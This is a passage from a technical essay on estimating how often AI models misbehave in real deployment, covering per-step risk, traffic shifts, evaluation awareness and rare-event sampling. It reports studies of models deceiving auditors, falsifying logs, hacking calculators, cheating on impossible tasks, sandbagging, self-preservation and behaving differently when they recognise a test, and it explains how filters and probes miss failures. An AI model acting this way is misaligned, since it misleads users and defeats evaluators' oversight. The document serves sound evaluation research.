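A small risk at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of misbehaving at each step and the steps are independent, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of misbehaving at least once in 100 steps. In a ten-step test, the same agent would misbehave in fewer than 10% of runs. Real tasks can reach 100 steps. SWE-chat contains about 2 million tool calls in almost 18,000 sessions, an average of about 110 per session.

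If an agent has a 1% risk of misbehaving at each step, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure when failures are independent, but a lower chance when they cluster. Suppose the agent misbehaves at 10% of the steps in one task out of ten, and never in the others. The average is still 1% per step, or one failure per task, but only about 10% of tasks contain any failures.

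Tang and colleagues found that conflicts between the agent's work and the developer's wishes cluster across sessions. After a session with at least one conflict, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without a conflict. Some repositories are probably harder for agents, and some developers complain more readily. Steps within one task have even more in common than neighboring sessions do, so their failures probably cluster more.

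To measure a rate per task, evaluators should therefore run whole tasks of realistic length instead of extrapolating from a rate per step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also recommends matching the length of real runs, after a long-running model in limited internal use misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed.

### Missing triggers and wordings

Tests miss some common triggers because nobody has thought of them. Arithmetic would have seemed an unlikely trigger for deception before GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, in which the model passed off sums as web searches. Any conversation that calls for a calculation and gives the model a browser can trigger this behavior.

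Sheahan searched for unknown triggers by having models pick out conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. The search can find new triggers, but it can't measure how common they are, because it oversamples failures that upset users. It may also miss much sycophancy, which tends to please users.

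Tests can also include requests that users make but word them differently than users do. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the new versions better at eliciting harmful replies. They then estimated how often open-weight models would give a harmful reply. Rewording a request while keeping its meaning could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. The models answered single messages without extended reasoning, so the effect may differ in size in other systems.

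This sensitivity to wording can make an estimate too low or too high. Suppose people phrase a request in 25 equally common ways, and a model fails once in a million replies on 24 of them and once in five on the other one. Its average failure rate on the request is 0.8%. A designer who picks one wording at random will choose a nearly harmless one 96% of the time and conclude that the model almost never fails. A designer who searches for the worst wording will report a rate of 20%, which is 25 times the average. To estimate the average, the designer needs to sample many wordings in proportion to how often users send them.

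### Changes in traffic over time

Even a correct prevalence estimate can go out of date. Williams and colleagues list several reasons why sampled conversations may differ from later ones: new applications, world events, new tools and connectors, seasonal patterns and changes in privacy settings. A privacy change can alter the sample even if people use the product as before, because it changes which conversations the developer can study.

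The way people use coding agents can change quickly. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which an agent wrote practically all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Code from such sessions introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people and agents wrote together. The average number of vulnerabilities per line could therefore rise even if the agents stayed the same.

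A shift in traffic can also look like an improvement in models. In Tang and colleagues' data, conflicts per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, but part of the decline may come from a change in tools. Command-line agents, which had 0.051 conflicts per message compared with 0.132 for agents built into code editors, became a larger part of the data over the same period. Inaccurate self-reports also made up a growing share of the conflicts, so a test set that matched the conflicts of early 2025 would give this kind of deception too little weight a year later.

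Misbehavior rates vary even while the same model stays in use. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. At the median across categories, rates varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, but above the 75th percentile the change between models was larger.

The weekly variation may have causes other than traffic. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, and some of the variation is probably chance. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or roughly 15,000 a week. At GPT-5's production rate for violence, 7.7 per 100,000, a typical week would contain about one failure, so the weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero by chance. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent traffic to keep estimates current, although a longer period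 covers seasonal changes better.

Triggers can also become more common as users learn what works. Someone who gets a better answer by objecting may object more often, and a prompt that defeats a model's safety rules can spread, as many copied jailbreaks in WildChat did. If a jailbreak works half the time and its share of traffic grows from one in ten million turns to one in 10,000, its contribution to the natural rate rises from 0.005 to 5 failures per 100,000 turns, even though the model hasn't changed.

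Attackers are a particular problem for prevalence estimates because they look for contexts with a high m(x), as adversarial test designers do. This moves the deployment distribution toward the test distribution. Developers counteract it by blocking known jailbreaks and banning accounts, which gives attackers a reason to look for new jailbreaks.

A new model can also change how often its own triggers occur. People push back when they dislike an answer, so a franker model may get more pushback than the sycophantic model it replaces. An evaluator who uses the old model's traffic to estimate how common pushback is would then underestimate how often this trigger occurs with the new model.

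### Whether past traffic can represent future traffic

Because of these changes, there may be no stable deployment distribution to estimate. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that past conversations alone can't identify the process that produces future ones, because what people type next depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and the work they are doing. An analyst can write down a distribution P(x), but future users need not follow it. They conclude that a benchmark average doesn't guarantee how a system will perform without a justified link between the evaluation data and future use. Tang and colleagues similarly describe their own data as a snapshot of a rapidly evolving practice rather than a stable distribution.

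Williams and colleagues accept that use changes, so they treat an estimate as conditional on the traffic they sampled. For example, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers on violence in 11.3 of every 100,000 sampled ChatGPT turns from November 12 to December 9, 2025. That statement doesn't require traffic to stay the same, and neither does an estimate of how often a new model would have failed on the same conversations. Either one becomes a forecast only if the evaluator assumes that later traffic will be similar, which the developer can check when that traffic arrives.

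Some evidence suggests that the assumption can hold well enough between successive models. Williams and colleagues estimate that, for GPT-5.4, using conversations from GPT-5.2's period would by itself have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5 in any category. They caution that this doesn't show how well old traffic would work after a sudden change in what models can do, such as access to a new kind of tool.

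The objection is strongest for rare failures. If a new kind of request makes up a share d of future traffic, and the model behaves as before on the rest, the natural rate can rise by at most d. If d is 0.1%, the rise hardly matters for a failure that occurs in several percent of conversations. But if the model gives unsafe answers on violence to a tenth of the new requests, they add 10 failures per 100,000 turns, which would nearly double GPT-5.1's rate of such answers.

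Mukundan and colleagues accept that past data may support a distribution for a bounded workflow. This is more plausible for a hotel's booking assistant that handles a few tasks in two languages than for a general chatbot. For open-ended products, they recommend testing scenarios across a range of plausible environments and making narrower claims. They want regulators to require explicit limits on which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions a claim covers.

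An evaluator with a stratified estimate can account for plausible changes in traffic by varying each stratum's share. In the earlier sycophancy example, users push back in 5% of turns and the natural rate is about 0.5%. If pushback rises to 15% of turns, the rate becomes 1.3%. The evaluator can publish the 0.5% rate with the dates and product it covers, and give 1.3% as the expected rate if pushback triples.

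## When a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test

Reweighting only changes how much each test result counts, so it can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. If a model cheats on 2% of impossible tasks in a test but 10% of them in real use, an evaluator who knows exactly how common impossible tasks are in real use will still multiply that share by 2% instead of 10%.

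Write m_test(x) for the conditional rate in the test and m_use(x) for the conditional rate in deployment. With perfect weights and a very large test, the estimate of the natural rate is off by:

error = Σ P(x) [m_test(x) − m_use(x)]

The test distribution Q doesn't appear in this formula, so neither better weights nor more test prompts can reduce the error.

The two rates would be equal if x included the whole context. In practice, evaluators match tests to traffic on a few features, such as the trigger or the wording of the request, and leave out others, such as file names, the developer's instructions and exact tool outputs. The rates differ when the model responds to something the evaluator left out, including signs that it is in a test.

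### An error in either direction

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a_test of test runs and a share a_use of real tasks. If it misbehaves at rate m_S when it suspects a test and at rate m_N when it doesn't, then:

m_test − m_use = (a_test − a_use) × (m_S − m_N)

Two hypothetical agents each suspect a test in 80% of test runs and 5% of real tasks. Impossible tasks make up 1% of their work, and neither agent cheats on other tasks.

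| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating when it suspects a test | 2% | 10% |
| Cheating when it doesn't | 10% | 2% |
| Rate on impossible tasks in the test | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Rate on impossible tasks in use | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Estimated natural rate | 0.036% | 0.084% |
| True natural rate | 0.096% | 0.024% |

Agent A behaves well when it suspects a test, while Agent B cheats more, perhaps because it treats the task as a game. The estimated cheating rate is therefore too low for A and too high for B, so a customer comparing the estimates would choose A, even though A cheats four times as often as B in real use.

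The formula also shows that awareness causes no error if the model suspects a test equally often in testing and deployment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A model asked to help change another model's values might suspect a test even in a real laboratory, so this suspicion also arises in deployment if the mix of tasks is the same. A fake-looking tool output, however, raises suspicion only in the test.

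### Three measures of awareness in GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behavior in production with its behavior in a collection of traditional evaluations, using three measures:

| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Production |
|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 26.8% (scheming tests) | 0.018% |
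| The model reasons about grading or oversight ("metagaming") | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector was a separate GPT-5.2 call that read the finished transcript and judged where it came from. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Its success shows that the transcripts are easy to tell apart, but not that the model noticed the difference while working or acted on it. The detector recognized mathematics tests about as reliably as scheming tests, and recognizing a mathematics test need not change the answer. Many of its false alarms in production came from users informally trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments.

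Reasoning that mentions an alignment test is stronger evidence, because the idea came up during the task. If awareness affected behavior only when the model stated it, awareness could have shifted the measured scheming rate by at most about 27 percentage points. But models can also recognize tests without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. At its best layer, the probe separated benchmark prompts from WildChat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs did not state any awareness of being tested, and the probe's score barely predicted which prompts would produce outputs that did.

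Metagaming is broader than recognizing a test, since a model can reason about how someone will grade its work without deciding whether it is in a test. It can accompany good or bad behavior. OpenAI tracked its o3 model from a late stage of capability training to release. In a test of falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model stopped metagaming in the first test or only stopped writing it down.

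None of these measures gives m_S − m_N, the change in misbehavior that awareness causes. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 comes closer, because it checks for internal signs of awareness connected to a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card contains little or no information on the size or direction of the effect. Readers need both to correct the published misbehavior rates.

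Some evaluators have withheld assessments or full results because a model recognized that it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results on three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often recognized the tests, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in similar real situations.

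### Correlations between awareness and deception

The simplest way to look for an effect is to compare test runs with and without stated awareness. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* makes this comparison. GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14.4% of all samples, but in 7.2% of those with covert actions. Covert actions are Apollo's term for deceptive behavior such as falsifying measurements. Samples in which the model showed awareness were therefore about half as likely as the average sample to contain covert actions.

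Within most individual test environments, Apollo found no significant link between recognizing a test and deceiving less. In one environment, about covertly breaking rules, samples where the model recognized the test contained more deception (a correlation of 0.27), apparently because the model reasoned longer about the ethical conflict before breaking the rule. Pooling environments can make recognition appear linked to less deception if a model often recognizes an environment where it rarely deceives and seldom recognizes another where it deceives more.

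Apollo no longer treats the overall correlation as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaves better when it recognizes a test, but its data can't rule out an effect. The data consisted of 3,110 samples from 22 environments, or about 141 each. At GPT-5's average deception rate of about 2.5%, a typical environment would contain three or four deceptive samples, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

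### Rewriting tests to look like real use

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to change awareness directly. They took 371 role-play scenarios, such as an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame when the manager asks why. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more conversational versions of each. A probe scored how much each version resembled deployment, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one, or the original if no rewrite scored higher. Six models answered both versions, and grading models labeled each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal. The changes are in percentage points:

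| Model | Deceptive on the original | Change in deceptive | Change in honest | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | −39.1 | +16.7 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | −35.6 | +13.2 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | −29.1 | +31.5 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | −23.5 | +5.1 | +18.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92% | −22.6 | +7.8 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | −2.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

Deception rates were about 25 points lower on average with the realistic prompts than with the original ones. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless describe benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds, which would fit if the realistic prompts had produced more deception.

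The rewrite also changed the task, so test awareness may not explain the drop. In the original deadline scenario, the model plays the employee and answers the manager. In the rewrite, a user asks what to tell the manager, and Claude Opus 4.1 recommends honesty. A model could be willing to lie in character but unwilling to advise a real person to lie, whether or not it suspects a test.

Another weakness is that the researchers built the probe on the activations of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, but used it to choose the rewrites for all six. Llama had the largest drop in deception, which Xiong and colleagues say may be partly because the probe was built on it. Even by the probe's own threshold, only 26.4% of the prompts looked like deployment after rewriting, up from 14.8%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the measured changes are lower bounds, but if the change of task caused the drop,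 more realistic prompts would not necessarily increase it.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Later experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test matter more than whether it recognizes one. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable production situations, so reweighting the evaluation failure rate to deployment traffic would give an estimate that is too high. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between test and production was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

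Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They used 55 harmful requests chosen because they produced the most awareness. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it suspected a test of its capabilities, and 79.8% when it suspected a test of its safety. Some of this could come from differences between prompts, so they also inserted sentences into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. The refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points lower after a sentence about testing the ability to follow complex instructions than after one about testing the ability to refuse. An evaluator who only records that a model recognized a test therefore can't tell whether to adjust the measured rate up or down.

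The effect can also differ between successive models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt agents into cheating, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated about 0.6 times as often as the older one without the line, and about 0.13 times as often with it. The result is tentative and covers a single environment, which peralice chose because the line seemed most revealing there. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, so it doesn't behave well in every test.

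Other researchers change a model's test awareness by steering, which means altering its activations as it runs. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering one model toward awareness cut its self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while steering it away from awareness changed little. This drop is hard to interpret because steering may alter the behavior directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, show how this happens in QwQ-32B, another open-weight model. When they suppressed neurons associated with stated awareness, refusals fell even in runs that had never mentioned a test. The loss of the awareness text explained only 4% to 10% of the decrease, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing.

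### Instructions and conversation history

A model can also behave differently in a test than in deployment without suspecting a test, because the two differ in other ways. In Apollo's log-falsification test, GPT-5 deceived auditors in 3.4% of runs when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gave it a goal. Adding that nothing else mattered raised the rate to 21%. For OpenAI's o3, the same addition raised the rate of false reports only from 0% to 1%.

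Weighting can correct a difference like this if the evaluator treats the wording of the goal as a trigger. If 5% of comparable real tasks had such a strongly worded goal, the combined rate for GPT-5 would be about 4.3%.

Adding a system prompt that says the model is deployed doesn't reliably stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models with such a prompt whether they were being tested, and they said yes 15% to 55% of the time. Text written in the style of AI researchers raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points, so real users who write that way may also make a model suspect a test. Baek and colleagues suggest that models sometimes misbehave to give researchers an interesting result, which would inflate misbehavior rates measured in tests, but their experiments can't distinguish this from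 strategic deception.

The conversation history can also introduce a selection effect. Souly and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and simulates tool outputs for another. The simulating model can rewind the conversation and try again, and it often does so after the other model refuses or remarks that it is being tested. If a model refuses half the time and the simulating model retries after each refusal, up to three attempts in total, only 12.5% of runs end in a refusal. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over attempts.

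### Working tools

Agents depend on files, websites and services that a test has to imitate. To make the imitation more realistic, Souly and colleagues copied Claude Code's system prompt and tools, then ran ordinary tasks from UK AISI's use of the agent through their simulation. Models could barely tell these runs from real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models still rated runs with an opportunity for sabotage as more test-like than real use. The more realistic simulation had removed most of the suspicion caused by the environment, but not the suspicion caused by the task.

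Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate tool outputs for about 120,000 internal coding-agent runs. At first, a second model comparing a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the second model were guessing.

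Small differences in the environment can distort an estimate even when the prompts are real. When Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, they underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay environment and production rather than to a change in what users asked.

### Safety filters outside the model

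Many products put filters around the model, so a test of the model alone measures a different system from the one people use. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes classifiers that detect dangerous requests to Fable 5, such as those about cyberattacks or biology. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers these requests, while the API blocks them by default. The misbehavior rate on dangerous requests in natural traffic therefore depends on what the classifiers miss, as well as on Opus 4.8's answers in the apps and the block in the API.

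The requests that get past a filter may also be the ones that mislead the model, so multiplying the model's failure rate by the share of requests that pass the filter can give the wrong answer. Suppose 90% of dangerous requests are open about their purpose. The filter blocks 99% of these, and the model alone would fail on 1% of them. The other 10% are disguised, and here the filter blocks 20% and the model alone would fail on 50%. Across all dangerous requests, the model alone would fail on 5.9% and the filter lets 8.9% through. Multiplying these rates gives 0.5%, but the true failure rate with the filter in place is 4.0%, nearly eight times as high. To measure the true rate, the evaluator has to send the same requests through the whole product.

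## Estimating rare failures by oversampling risky prompts

An evaluator with a log of real conversations can set each one's probability of entering the test in advance, with higher probabilities for risky conversations. Each result is then weighted by one divided by that probability, so the weights are known and don't have to be estimated. If the screen for risk is useful, the test sample contains more failures than a random sample of the same size.

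Suppose an automated screen reads a million logged conversations and marks 10,000 as risky. The evaluator draws 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the rest, replays them with a new model, and finds 50 failures among the risky conversations and one among the others. Each tested conversation from the risky group stands for 10,000/5,000 = 2 conversations in the log, and each of the others stands for 990,000/5,000 = 198:

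estimated failures = 50 × 2 + 1 × 198 = 298 per million conversations

The raw rate is 51 in 10,000, about 17 times the reweighted estimate. Two thirds of that estimate comes from a single failure among the 5,000 unmarked conversations. Without that failure the estimate would be 100 per million, and with one more like it, 496. At 95% confidence, one failure in 5,000 is compatible with the unmarked group contributing anywhere from 5 to 1,100 failures per million. The risky group's contribution of 100 is uncertain by only about 10.

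### How good the screen has to be

A poor screen doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every conversation keeps some chance of selection, but it can make the estimate less precise than no screen at all. The screen in the example seems to catch only a third of the failures. These are the approximate standard errors for 10,000 tests, in failures per million, compared with those for a screen that catches 95% of the same 298 failures:

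| Design | Screen catches a third | Screen catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no screen | 170 | 170 |
| 5,000 from each group | 200 | 60 |
| Neyman's rule | 150 | 50 |

With the weaker screen, the equal split does worse than random sampling because it halves the sample from the group where most failures occur. With the better screen, the equal split is about as precise as a random sample of 90,000 conversations.

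For rare failures, Neyman's rule means selecting conversations in proportion to the square root of their expected failure rate. The risky conversations in the example fail 50 times as often as the others, so the evaluator should select them about seven times as often, whereas the equal split selects them 99 times as often. If the screen produces a risk score instead of a yes or no, the evaluator can vary the chance of selection with the score.

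Confirming that a screen misses few failures takes many tests. Even if the model passed all 5,000 unmarked conversations, the upper limit for that group would be about 590 failures per million. Lowering it to 50 would take about 59,000 conversations with no failures.

### Dangerous encounters in driverless-car tests

Engineers have tested driverless cars this way for years, because crashes are so rare that a car might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate its safety. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) simulates highway traffic in which the surrounding cars mostly behave like human drivers but sometimes make a dangerous move.

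They first used recordings of real traffic to calculate how often drivers brake, accelerate or change lanes in a given situation. At each step, the simulation multiplies the frequency of every possible maneuver by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash, then adds up the results for each car. It samples the maneuver of the car with the highest total from a distribution tilted toward dangerous maneuvers, while all other cars keep to natural frequencies. This changes only about 1.5% to 1.7% of the maneuvers near the tested car.

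The more the test raised the probability of a crash, the less that crash counts. If drivers normally cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times and the test makes them do so once in ten, a crash that follows has a weight of 1/1,000, the ratio of the normal probability to the test probability. If a run has several altered maneuvers, its weight is the product of their ratios. The test alters few maneuvers because these products would vary enormously if it altered every one.

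One simulated car crashed in 4.6% of the 400-meter test runs, about 285,000 times its rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the rates of all five crash types matched those from natural traffic to within the test's precision. Estimating this car's crash rate to within 30% took about 23,000 runs instead of 141 million, or 6,000 times fewer. A second car needed 500 times fewer runs.

The estimated chance of a crash may be wrong because it comes from a stand-in for the tested car. The simulation therefore draws a fixed share of the critical maneuvers at their natural frequencies. If that share is one half, no maneuver can have a weight above 2, however wrong the estimate is. Language model evaluators can limit the weights in the same way by drawing part of the test at random from all traffic.

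In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when to make dangerous moves. The simulated car crashed in 0.32% of runs, compared with 0.000016% in natural traffic, and the test needed about 2,100 times fewer runs. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that would have required more than 20 million natural runs on each.

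In one version of the training, the network learned from the situations it was generating itself. Crashes became more frequent, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A test that produces many failures can therefore still miss the kinds that matter most in real use.

The driving method depends on a model of traffic that assigns a probability to each of 33 maneuvers. The crash rates it estimates apply to the traffic in that model, which in the 2021 study represents daytime highway driving on dry roads. Nobody can write down such a probability for every prompt users might type. Sampling from a log of conversations avoids this problem, because the evaluator only needs to know each logged conversation's chance of being selected.

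### Searching over prompts

If failures are too rare to appear even in a large log, an evaluator can sample prompts from a distribution with known probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using very small models with one, two or four layers. They built inputs by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) independently from a fixed list, such as Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code. They estimated how often a model would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next.

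Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to find most of the events even once. The importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that favored the target token, then used importance weights to correct for that search. A second group of methods, activation extrapolation, fitted a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from it to estimate the rare event's probability.

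Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. But importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the event, and if it finds none, its estimate will probably be zero. Activation extrapolation needs no such examples, but it relies on assumptions about values far outside the observed range.

Multilevel splitting also estimates rare events, by breaking a small probability into a product of larger ones. The evaluator scores inputs by how close they come to causing a failure, keeps the top tenth, generates new variants that score at least as high, and repeats. Six levels, each with a pass rate of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent inputs per level, 6,000 runs would estimate that probability to within about 23%, while random sampling would need over 18 million runs for the same precision. In practice the variants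 resemble each other, so splitting needs more than 6,000 runs to be that precise.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts this technique to language models. Text is hard to change in small steps, so the method works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally. However, some of these activations may not correspond to any prompt a user could type.

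The estimated failure rate also depends on which prompts the evaluator treats as natural. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make models use extreme amounts of compute. Across ten open-weight and two frontier models, the estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, so even a precise estimate for an invented distribution can't be taken as the rate in natural traffic.

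### Sampling rare replies to one prompt

The methods described so far look for unusual prompts, but a model can also give an unusual reply to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

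To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they created an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations. The unsafe version writes the replies, and each harmful reply gets this weight:

weight = probability of the reply under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose half of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and those harmful replies have an average weight of 0.0002. The original model's failure rate on this prompt is then about 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000. If the original model had written the 500 replies itself, there would have been a 95% chance that none were harmful. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

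Small differences multiply, as in the driving tests. If the two versions differ by 5% in the probability of each token, always in the same direction, the ratio for a 200-token reply exceeds 17,000. Angell and colleagues can let the unsafe version write only the beginning of a reply and have the original model finish it. The weight then depends only on the first few tokens, because the probabilities of the later ones cancel out.

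The unsafe version also has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term "under-coverage" for cases where the unsafe version seldom produces some of the original's failures. Suppose the original model gives harmful advice openly in one reply per 100,000 and disguised as fiction in nine per 100,000, but the unsafe version gives the disguised advice only once in 10,000 replies. In 95% of tests with 500 replies, no disguised advice appears, and the estimate is about a tenth of the true rate. If one such reply appears, its weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to about 18 times the true rate.

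Other methods let the original model write everything but change which partial replies it continues. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a batch of replies at intervals and group them by the model's internal state or by how harmful they look so far. They copy replies in small groups and drop some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. If two of 100 partial replies look harmful, the method might continue a total of 50 copies of those two, which share a weight of 0.02, and 50 of the others, which share 0.98. The estimate is right on average even if the groups predict failure poorly.

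*Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models* (August 2026 preprint, cited in *PosteriorBench*, 2026) combines levels with another technique for steering partly written replies toward a rare outcome.

Liu and colleagues also retested Angell and colleagues' method, with less favorable results. On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for Liu and colleagues' method. However, the altered model in this test gave harmful replies at most 1.6 times as often as the original, so using it could hardly have reduced the number of samples needed by much. The failures, at 0.25% to 3.8% of replies, were also common enough that plain sampling with the same number of replies would typically have been off by less than 30%.

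Another test used a rarer event, a toxic story that a small model wrote about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of Liu and colleagues' method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Angell and colleagues' method needed about 1.6 times as many as plain sampling, judging by how much its estimates varied over 40 runs. So the saving from an altered model depends heavily on the model, the behavior and how well the evaluator tunes it.

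Replies sampled under one definition of failure can also give poor estimates under another. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made failures 6.6 times as common, and reused the replies they had already sampled. The estimate from the altered model was 58% too low because that model had concentrated on the original kind of failure. Estimates from their own method were off by 1% to 14%. A developer whose content policy changes often would therefore save less by sampling from an unsafe model than the first estimate suggests.

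### From one prompt to all traffic

These output methods estimate m(x), the conditional rate for a single prompt. To get a natural rate, the evaluator must still average m(x) over prompts drawn from traffic, or over a designed sample with known weights. Either sample needs more than one prompt per topic, because rewording a request can change its failure rate by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues leave estimates over ordinary users' prompts to future work.

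Whether precise conditional rates help depends on how the risk is spread. If the evaluator draws n prompts from traffic, the variance of the estimated natural rate μ is:

with one reply per prompt: μ(1 − μ)/n

with the exact m(x) for each prompt: Var(m)/n

Two products can have the same natural failure rate of 5 per 100,000 but differ in how the risk is spread across prompts. In the first, one prompt in 10,000 makes the model fail half the time and all others are safe. Knowing each prompt's failure rate m(x) exactly, rather than sampling one reply per prompt, only halves the number of prompts needed for the same precision. In the second, half of all prompts carry a failure risk of one in 10,000 and the rest are safe, so exact rates cut the number of prompts by a factor of 20,000. If estimating each rate takes 500 replies, the evaluator of the first product would do better to sample one reply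 to each of 500 different prompts.

An evaluator can combine the two kinds of oversampling by selecting risky conversations from the log more often, then sampling unsafe replies more often within each one, and multiplying the two weights. This makes the estimate of the risky group's contribution more precise, but it can't reveal failures among prompts that never enter the sample.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

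Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks at a scale larger than any test by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small sample. They measure m(x) for each query, take the ten highest values, and convert each to a score:

score = −ln(−ln m(x))

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that under certain conditions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten scores and extend it. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 queries, a tenfold rarer query might have a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 5/6, and the method assumes that it will keep shrinking by that factor:

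| Riskiest query in | Failure rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |

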